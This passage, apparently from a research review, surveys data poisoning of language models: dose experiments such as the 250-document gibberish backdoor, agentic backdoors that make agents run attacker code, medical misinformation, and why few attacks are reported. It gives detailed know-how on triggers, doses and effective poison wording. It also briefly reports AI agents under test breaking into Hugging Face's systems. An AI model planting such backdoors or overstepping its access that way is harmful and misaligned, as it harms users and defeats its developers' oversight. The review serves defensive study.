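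But anyone can use these tools, including the company that trains the system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of other people and trained a model to recognise faces with or without the alterations. The model's error rate was no higher for people who used the tools than for the average person. They also trained a detector that identified altered photographs almost perfectly.

A company could defeat the tools without knowing about them, by waiting for better models. An April 2021 update to Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against another model published a month earlier. Switching to the update didn't protect people who had used the old version. If half of a person's photographs had the old alterations and half the new ones, the targeted model's error rate was only 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race,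 because users can't change a photograph after a company has copied it, while the company can keep trying new methods on it. Artists who use Nightshade face a similar problem, since researchers have built tools to remove its alterations.

The argument is weaker for chatbots. Faces change slowly, so a company can rely on old photographs and ignore any altered with a newer tool, but a chatbot's developer needs recent text. If a poisoning campaign is secret, the developer also has no tool to test defences against. Fawkes exploits weaknesses in particular models, which later models may not share, whereas a comment recommending a water filter could influence any model that learns from text. Draganov and colleagues found that their poison worked for more targets on the largest of three Gemma 3 models than on the smaller two.

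The two kinds of poisoner also differ in how many systems they have to fool and for how long. Someone hiding from face recognition has to fool every future system for years. The water-filter company could profit from a single popular chatbot recommending its product for a few months, even if the developer later found the comments and retrained the model.

### Why language models are harder to test

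Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the attacks studied earlier on simpler models. Koh and colleagues could measure damage by counting misclassified emails. If a poisoner wants a chatbot to spread misinformation, researchers first have to decide which answers are misinformation. They often leave that decision to another language model, which can make mistakes.

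The strongest attack is also hard to find, because nobody has a good way to search for the most effective poisoned text, and later stages of training may overwrite what the model learned from it. A failed attack may only mean that the researchers chose poor examples. Proper tests are also expensive, because they require training one model with the poison and another without it. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged most of their results over 100 trials, each with its own training run. At $1 million a run, which is less than many large language models cost, one such result would cost $100 million.

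Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from artificial puzzles to real security. They also acknowledge that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but reply that this is little evidence about the worst case. They recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically work on smaller, precisely defined problems. Phantom Transfer partly fits this recommendation, since anyone can count how often a model names Ronald Reagan, and fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. But such experiments can't show how the same poison would affect a large model if it entered at the start of pretraining.

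### What the contests leave out

Most of these studies test whether an attack can work, not whether it would be worth the effort. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Koh and colleagues' figure of 27 seconds covers only the computation, not the work of obtaining the clean data or getting the poison into the training set. Draganov and colleagues assume that a developer has already accepted a poisoned dataset, but persuading the developer to accept it could take the most effort in a real attack.

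Researchers also usually know which model and defence they are attacking. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, one newer attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the model but only 8.5% when the attacker did not. A real developer may combine several kinds of defence. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) discusses such combinations in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to it. Adaptive attacks had broken leading defences there, but all of those attacks had targeted defences of a single type.

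Some defences work only if part of them stays secret. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a backdoor detector that adds a user's input to a harmful request the model normally refuses, then checks whether the refusal changes, as it might if the input contained a hidden trigger. When an attacker who knew the exact request trained the model to keep refusing it, the detector did worse than random guessing. The researchers call this scenario unrealistic because a defender can choose from a practically unlimited number of requests.

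Keeping a defence secret doesn't always help much. Nasr and colleagues broke one prompt-injection defence 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. But their program could keep trying until an attack worked, which a poisoner usually can't do.

Rando and colleagues accept that secret and complicated defences have protected users, but warn that the secrecy and complexity also prevent independent testing. The filters in these published tests may be better or worse than the ones companies use, and outsiders cannot compare them.

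## Training experiments on how much poison is needed

An attacker only needs to get enough poison past a developer's filters, however good they are. Researchers measure how much is enough by poisoning training data, training models on it and checking whether the planted behaviour appears. In early pretraining experiments, they expressed this amount as a share of the data. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors, which would make large models easier to poison than the early figures implied.

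### Poisoning 0.1% of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through fine-tuning. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data.

The researchers tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat private text from earlier in the conversation, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to prefer one product to another, or to give the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer.

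Three of the four attacks survived. The gibberish backdoor ruined up to 100% of replies when the trigger was present, while the same models wrote normally without it. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more private text than a hand-written attack could extract from clean models. The false beliefs and product preferences also persisted, although Graf and colleagues later found that planted brand preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger still changed the replies, often into incoherent text, but did not consistently make them less safe.

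Zhang and colleagues then tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect, but 0.0001% did not.

In a trillion-token dataset, 0.1% is a billion tokens, so an attacker would have to publish a great deal of text. If an attack needs a fixed share of the dataset, that amount grows with the dataset. But all of these models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment could not show whether the attack depended on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

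### 250 documents in 72 models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, making 72 models in total.

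Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents through the training data. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

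perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a very high perplexity because the model can't predict them.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase at the end of training was above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the dose for the largest model was

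250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the usual training data. That share was more than 20 times as large as for the largest model, but the effect was similar. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length.

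In the extra runs on the smaller models, a model with 2 billion parameters was about as badly affected after training on 80 billion tokens as after 20 billion, so dilution made little difference even when the model's size stayed the same. This helps to rule out the explanation that larger models made up for the dilution from their larger datasets because they learn more from each example.

The earlier experiments fit this result fairly well. The lowest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was a million tokens, or 0.001% of 100 billion. The next dose down, 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. In the 72 models, 420,000 tokens worked and 168,000 did not. The documents differed in length and form, but in both studies, teaching a model to write gibberish seems to take between 100,000 and a million tokens.

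### The same pattern in other tests

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The researchers continued training from the halfway point on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. They measured the attack success rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appeared when a test input contained the trigger. At every share of poison, the rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

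Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, however many examples contribute to each. A real attacker's documents would usually be far enough apart in the training data for this not to matter.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That was 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

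The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning may still rise very slowly as the dataset grows. Formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results imply that an attacker would need only about three to five more for a dataset of 100,000 examples than for one of 1,000, though they warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. Poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 20 examples when each update changed the parameters a lot, and about 90 when the updates were smaller. An attacker outside the company cannot choose the size of the updates.

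### How later training weakens a backdoor

Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison. When they put all of Llama's poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to train against a strange behaviour they don't know about.

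The researchers did not turn the 72 gibberish models into chatbots, so they did not show that 250 poisoned documents can compromise a finished product. Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor that did survive fine-tuning, but they wrote their poison as conversations, and the smallest dose that clearly worked had more than twice as many tokens as the 250 documents.

The largest of the 72 models was also small by 2026 standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as stealing data.

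### Harder behaviours need more poison

Experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but they also show that the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack made the model secretly call a software tool, and a run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000, more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. The attacker also had to keep poisoned examples from outnumbering clean ones, because otherwise the model called the tool even without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to notice.

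Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program controlled by the attacker. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of folder name that could appear in a user's own request.

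The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent ran the malicious command, and the share of requests for which it did so at least once.

| Model size (parameters) | Folder name, single attempt | Folder name, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
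| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The attack success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. The higher figures are reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against many users, but they do not describe what happens to a typical user. Some requests, and some of the three training runs behind each figure, were also much more vulnerable than others. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have produced the command at least once, but only 10.5% did.

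In one series of runs on the largest model, Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poison containing the rare string. The share of requests that produced the command at least once fell from 20% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01% poison. It was 1.4% with 0.0005% poison, but each figure comes from a single run, so the slight rise is probably chance. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed.

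The 2,500 documents were short, however, and contained only about 500,000 tokens in total, not much more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the number of documents or their total length matters more. The 270 comments in the invented water-filter campaign outnumber the 250 documents that worked in the gibberish experiments, but they total only about 13,000 tokens, roughly 3% as many.

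The wording of the poison mattered even more than these differences in length. In the largest model, the figure for the folder-name trigger was 92.7% with documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose and 3.2% with example conversations showing the behaviour. Better-written poison might therefore work at lower doses than these experiments suggest.

Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests and in some fine-tuning experiments. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 25% in a single run on one with 1.5 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) covers 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are more susceptible. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear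 effect of size only for the attack that leaked private text. The models these groups pretrained from scratch were all far smaller than leading chatbots, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

### When the share of poison still matters

For general damage, the share of poison still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's performance on ordinary text. They compared the perplexity of clean text for poisoned and unpoisoned models:

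damage = (perplexity for the poisoned model ÷ perplexity for the clean model) − 1

If the two perplexities are 21 and 20, the damage is 0.05. In the training runs, the damage was roughly proportional to eᵃ, where e is the poison's share of the data. The exponent a depended on the model's size and training time, and was usually not a whole number.

This was surprising because the simplest theory gives a = 2. Training on clean data brings a model's parameters to a point where its error is as low as possible. A small share of poison moves them a distance proportional to e from that point, and the error near it rises with the square of the distance. Doubling the poison should therefore quadruple the damage.

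Halder and colleagues explain the other exponents with a simplified model that learns many separate quantities from examples of very unequal size. A cap, τ, limits how much any one example can count. A low cap discards information from rare, large examples, but a high one lets each poisoned example do more harm. When there are only a few clean examples for each quantity, the damage is approximately

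K ÷ τ^q + C × e × τ²

The first term is the information lost to the cap, and the second is the harm from poison. K and C are constants, and q is larger when very large examples are rarer. The best cap is proportional to e^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to e^(q/(q+2)). When every quantity has plenty of clean examples, those examples dilute the poison, and the damage is instead proportional to e^(2−2/q).

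For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when clean examples are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful. If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the clean dataset grows a hundredfold, the general damage should therefore shrink in either case.

The theory doesn't cover backdoors, so it doesn't predict when a constant number of documents is enough to plant one. A poisoned model can have almost the same perplexity on clean text as a clean model and still write gibberish after a trigger. Halder and colleagues also needed extra assumptions to connect their simplified model to language models, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for very small shares of poison.

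Their case with few clean examples suggests why the number needed might stay constant, although they do not make this comparison. An invented trigger never appears in the clean data, so adding more clean text doesn't give the model examples that contradict the poison. If this is the reason, the number needed should grow with the dataset when the clean data often mentions the attacker's subject. This probably applies to a preference for one brand of water filter, since honest reviews would counteract the planted ones. The experiments on whether the number stays constant all used backdoors with triggers, so they don't settle whether it grows in such cases.

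### Medical misinformation

Medical facts also appear often in clean data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether planted misinformation could still change what a model says about them. They used a language model to write false medical articles and added these to The Pile, a public training dataset that includes much medical research. They used no trigger, so the trained model was meant to give harmful information to anyone who asked about the chosen subjects.

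Alber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. For the smaller models, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training data. In another test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. They paid less than $100 to generate 50,000 articles, so at that rate 2,000 would cost under $4.

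To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete short phrases about a medical subject, such as its treatment or risks, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. Standard tests did not reveal the problem, since the poisoned models matched clean ones on the mostly multiple-choice benchmarks that developers use to check medical knowledge.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that extracts medical claims from the models' answers and compares them with a database of accepted relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the filter's precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

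This experiment is closer to a realistic harm than the gibberish tests, but the low dose had a much weaker effect than a successful backdoor. It also doesn't show whether the effect depended on the number of false articles or their share of the data. If clean medical text counteracts the false articles, the same 2,000 articles would have less effect in a dataset ten times larger.

### From a known dose to a real attack

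In all these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get it through the crawler and the filters. At the rates that Graf and colleagues measured, about 4% of comments on crawled pages would survive, so an attacker would need to post roughly 6,300 comments to get 250 into a dataset. Poison made of random tokens, for which the required dose has been measured best, would probably survive less often, because quality filters can recognise it. Zhang and colleagues expect such filters to miss fluent text that promotes a product or a false belief.

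Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors, at several doses, in large commercial training runs. This would show how much poison it takes to backdoor a full-sized model and how much of the effect survives fine-tuning. It would not reveal whether anyone else had poisoned the same data, because the developers would be looking only for behaviours they planted themselves.

All the experiments in which researchers supply the poison can show that an attack is possible and how much poison it takes, but not how many people have tried it. Publishing the amount could even change how many people try. Poison Fountain cites the 250-document result. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might encourage attackers, but judged that publication would help defenders more, because attackers have to commit to an attack before defenders respond.

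## Why so few attacks have been reported

Training experiments show that poisoning can work, but there are few public reports of anyone trying it outside a laboratory. In the 2023 talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini contrasted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, with "almost no 'real' attacks". He attributed this to researchers often focusing on how much damage an attack could do and neglecting whether anyone could carry it out. A 2023 survey, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also describes the evidence of real attacks as limited. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues wrote more cautiously that little is known about how often attacks occur.

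Few attacks may have been reported because attacks are rare, because they stay hidden, or partly for both reasons. A developer who believes attacks are rare has much less reason to check its data.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers seldom use the methods researchers study, because easier ones work. The gradients in the title show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, which lets an attacker calculate the most effective change. Attackers weigh effort and expense against reward, and a criminal who can succeed by guessing has no reason to do the calculation. The paper quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritise such attacks when many more common ones already get past detection.

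The first case study describes the four layers of defence that Facebook uses to stop spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of model that academic researchers usually attack. A spammer who fools that model but posts from an obviously fake account is still blocked, and typically can't tell which layer blocked the post.

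The second concerns phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security company's detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector's image classifiers. The tricks were simple, such as blurring the logo (23 pages) or cropping it (20 pages), and phishers have used similar methods for decades.

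In the third, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the detector, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least effort, with 320 queries against 9,982 for the team in fourth place. But the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while one person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the dates exaggerate the difference in work. Even so, the number of queries doesn't measure the time or expertise an attack takes.

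All three cases involve evasion, so they don't show how often people poison training data. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but did not report searching for "poisoning".

The argument about costs does apply to poisoning, which is usually a means to another end. The water-filter company wants sales. It could buy advertisements, pay for reviews or plant pages for chatbots to find when they search the web, and it would see the results within days or weeks. Poisoning would take longer and give the company much less feedback.

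However, poisoning with text can be cheap. The false medical articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment cost very little to generate and required no gradient calculations. A comment planted for search engines or chatbots to find can also end up in a training set, so a promoter might poison a model without intending to. The argument that attacks are rare is therefore stronger for elaborate attacks on image classifiers than for planted text.

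Lack of motive may also become a weaker explanation with time. Carlini has argued that attacks on models used to be of only academic concern because hardly anyone relied on the models, and that attackers have more motive as companies use them more widely.

### From an attack to a public report

The public learns of a poisoning attack only if the poison takes effect, someone notices, an investigator traces the fault to the training data and establishes that somebody planted the poison deliberately, and the victim discloses the attack. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar series of filters for AI incidents in general. Biases at each stage multiply, so the public record heavily favours sudden, dramatic harm that is obviously due to AI. An attack that makes a chatbot slightly favour one brand is much less likely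 to appear in that record.

Many attempts probably fail because filters remove the poisoned data or later training weakens its effect. A failed attempt usually leaves no sign that outsiders could see.

Even if the poisoning works, ordinary tests may miss it. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by one string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than six years, and the tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour. An attacker might also keep a backdoor in reserve and never use it. Attacks without a trigger are easier to encounter, but users may not recognise them. For example, someone who gets a biased recommendation from a chatbot can't compare it with what a clean version would have recommended.

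Tracing a fault to the data is harder still. A false answer about a vaccine could come from a planted article, an honest mistake on a website, a page the chatbot found by search, or the model's tendency to make things up. Developers keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders can't look for the source. Employees can, but ITPro points out that a few hundred files easily escape notice in such large and varied collections. Apruzzese and colleagues describe researchers who got wrong translations from Google Translate by making certain changes to the characters in a sentence. The researchers couldn't see inside the system to tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepares its input.

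An investigator who finds the responsible text then has to work out why someone wrote it. The same fifty comments praising a water filter could come from satisfied customers, from a marketing firm trying to impress human readers, or from one trying to influence chatbots. Apruzzese and colleagues had the same difficulty with the phishing pages, and concluded that the only way to be completely certain how an attacker made one was to ask the attacker.

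### Why victims say nothing

An FBI operation against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, provided a rare measurement of how often victims report an attack. Agents secretly spent seven months inside the systems of a gang called Hive, where they could see whom it attacked. The bureau's director estimated that only 20% of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The victims' reasons for not reporting included fear of lawsuits and of the attackers leaking sensitive information, according to Axios' *Codebook*.

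The figure covers reports to the police, which may never become public. Ransomware victims also know that they have been attacked, because the attacker has to contact them to get paid. A poisoner usually has no need to contact the victim. A chatbot developer that admits its data was poisoned could also lose customers, reveal where the data came from and encourage other attackers.

The law often doesn't require developers to report attacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. A company that found poisoned comments in its data and deleted them before training would not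 have to report them under any of the four categories. The EU requires some developers to report serious incidents to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the regulators have no mandate to publish the reports.

Arnold and Llerena's main example is an incident that a company did disclose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI published an account, although the state laws arguably did not require one. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. When a developer finds poison in its own data, there may be no outside victim to announce it.

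Companies with shares or other securities registered in the United States also have to tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with such companies' official filings. The companies themselves had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. All 1,901 were already in public databases, mostly because of press coverage, so the figure doesn't show how many others companies kept secret, but it does show that investor filings are a poor place to look for them.

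US securities law can make it safer for a company to say nothing than to make a partial admission. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under one of the main rules against securities fraud, although the regulator can still act. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors, and the regulator has settled charges of this kind with Facebook and two other companies.

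### How much the silence reveals

An invented example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose that an attack has a 0.5 chance of taking effect. If it does, there is a 0.2 chance that someone notices, then a 0.3 chance that an investigator traces the fault to the data and establishes intent, and finally a 0.3 chance that the victim discloses it. The chance that an attack becomes public is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009

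One hundred attacks would therefore produce about one public case. The chance that ten attacks would produce none is 0.991¹⁰, or about 91%.

Suppose someone thinks ten attacks and no attacks are equally likely, then learns that there are no public cases. The chance of there being no public cases is 91% if there were ten attacks and 100% if there were none, so the probability of ten attacks falls only from 50% to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 1), or about 48%. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of attacks, each time starting with equal odds of that number and none.

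| Supposed number of attacks | Chance of no public case | Probability of that many attacks, after seeing no public case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 48% |
| 100 | 40% | 29% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |

With these numbers, the lack of public reports is good evidence that there haven't been 500 attacks, but very weak evidence that there haven't been ten. The result depends heavily on the assumed chances. If they were 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, an attack would become public 14% of the time, and the chance that none of ten attacks became public would be only 21%. Nobody has measured these chances for poisoning, so people who disagree about them can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same lack of reports.

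If attacks were common, victims' secrecy would not fully explain why so few have been reported. If every victim in the first version of the example disclosed what it knew, 100 attacks would still produce only three public cases. If instead someone noticed every attack that took effect, but victims disclosed attacks at the same rate as before, there would be between four and five public cases. At least with these invented numbers, better detection would therefore reveal more attacks than a disclosure law would.

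The calculation also assumes that every attack is equally likely to become public. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attacks are clumsy and each have a 9% chance of becoming public, while the other 90 are hidden too well to have any chance. The expected number of public cases is still 0.9, but any case that does appear will be a clumsy one. Investigators who studied only public cases would get a misleading idea of how poisoners work.

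### Searches that find nothing

Instead of waiting for reports, researchers can look for poison themselves. If they find none, they can still calculate a limit on how common it is. Suppose a share p of all datasets contains poison, and a perfect test checks n datasets chosen at random. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

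If 300 datasets all pass the test for poisoning, the share of poisoned datasets is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true share were above 1%, a search of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. Statisticians call this calculation, 3 divided by the number of datasets, the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

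No test for poison is perfect. Detection sensitivity, s, is the chance that a search finds a poisoning attack that is there. Each check then finds poison with probability p × s, so the limit becomes

p = 3 ÷ (n × s)

If the test in the example finds only one attack in ten, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If it finds only one in a hundred, the limit is 100%, so the search has ruled out nothing. Even researchers who examine whole image datasets for signs of past attacks can set a useful limit only if they know how often their method would find an attack.

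Sensitivity also differs between attacks. When Draganov and colleagues used direct questions to look for their poison, they detected the ordinary version much more reliably than the version with a trigger. Researchers can measure s by planting known poison and having a separate team search for it without being told what it is. They could plant the harmless backdoors that Zhang, Rando and colleagues proposed for commercial training runs. But this test measures sensitivity only to the kinds of poison the researchers thought to plant.

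The rule also applies only if the checks are independent and the sample represents the group of interest. Three hundred datasets drawn from Common Crawl share many of the same pages, so checking them provides much less evidence than checking 300 separate ones. A search of public datasets also provides little evidence about the data of a company that licenses its text from publishers.

The probability that the true share is below a 95% confidence limit also depends on what was known before the search, such as how much an attack costs and who might want to carry one out, so it may not be 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such information openly rather than relying on a deliberately cautious limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against combining several cautious limits, because the caution accumulates. If a developer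 multiplied an upper limit on the share of poisoned datasets by an upper limit on the share of those that change a model, the result would be more pessimistic than either limit alone suggests.

### Estimating hidden cases from two lists

When some cases are known, another method uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many are missing. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that disease researchers can use lists of patients in the same way, treating a patient who appears on both lists like a tagged animal caught again.

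Suppose one list contains 40 poisoning attacks, another contains 50, and 20 appear on both. The first list includes 20 of the second list's 50 cases, or 40%. If it includes the same share of all attacks, its 40 cases imply a total of 100. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version adjusted for small numbers:

total = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) ÷ (N₁₂ + 1) − 1

N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the lists, and N₁₂ is the number of attacks on both. In the example, this gives an estimated total of about 99 attacks. Since the two lists together contain 70 different attacks, about 29 would be missing from both.

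The method assumes that neither list relies on the other. Suppose the second list's editors copy the 20 attacks that only the first list had. Their list grows to 70 and the overlap to 40, so the simple calculation gives 40 × 70 ÷ 40 = 70. This is the number of attacks already known, so the estimate no longer includes the 30 or so hidden attacks, although nobody has found them.

Real incident lists depend on one another in this way. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of them, partly by matching records that linked to the same article or had the same AI Incident Database ID number. Mengesha and colleagues think that this database and the OECD's incident monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, mainly news articles. An attack that no journalist had heard of would usually be missing from both lists, even if the editors never looked at each other's work.

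*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, researchers can't tell whether the sources depend on each other. A third list taken from the news would not help much. Developers' internal security records would be more useful, but they are secret.

Errors can also make the estimate too high. The OECD monitor groups articles automatically in four-day windows, so it may record a single attack as several events when coverage continues for longer. If researchers then fail to match an event with the same attack on another list, they undercount the overlap and overestimate the total. A missed match has an especially large effect when there are few cases. With lists of three and four attacks, the adjusted formula gives a total of 9 if one attack appears on both and 19 if none does. Published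 incident totals are often too broad to help. The scheme that Allmendinger and colleagues used, for example, puts poisoning in the same category as jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft.

### Who publishes and why

What people publish about attacks also depends on what they gain from it. Researchers gain most from attacks that work, because a failed attack makes a less interesting paper, so the literature is likely to make attacks look easier than they are. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found that 72% focused on attacks and only 20% included experiments on real systems. Most attackers, by contrast, gain nothing from publicity, though artists and protesters are exceptions. Outsiders have occasionally learned more from leaked campaign plans.

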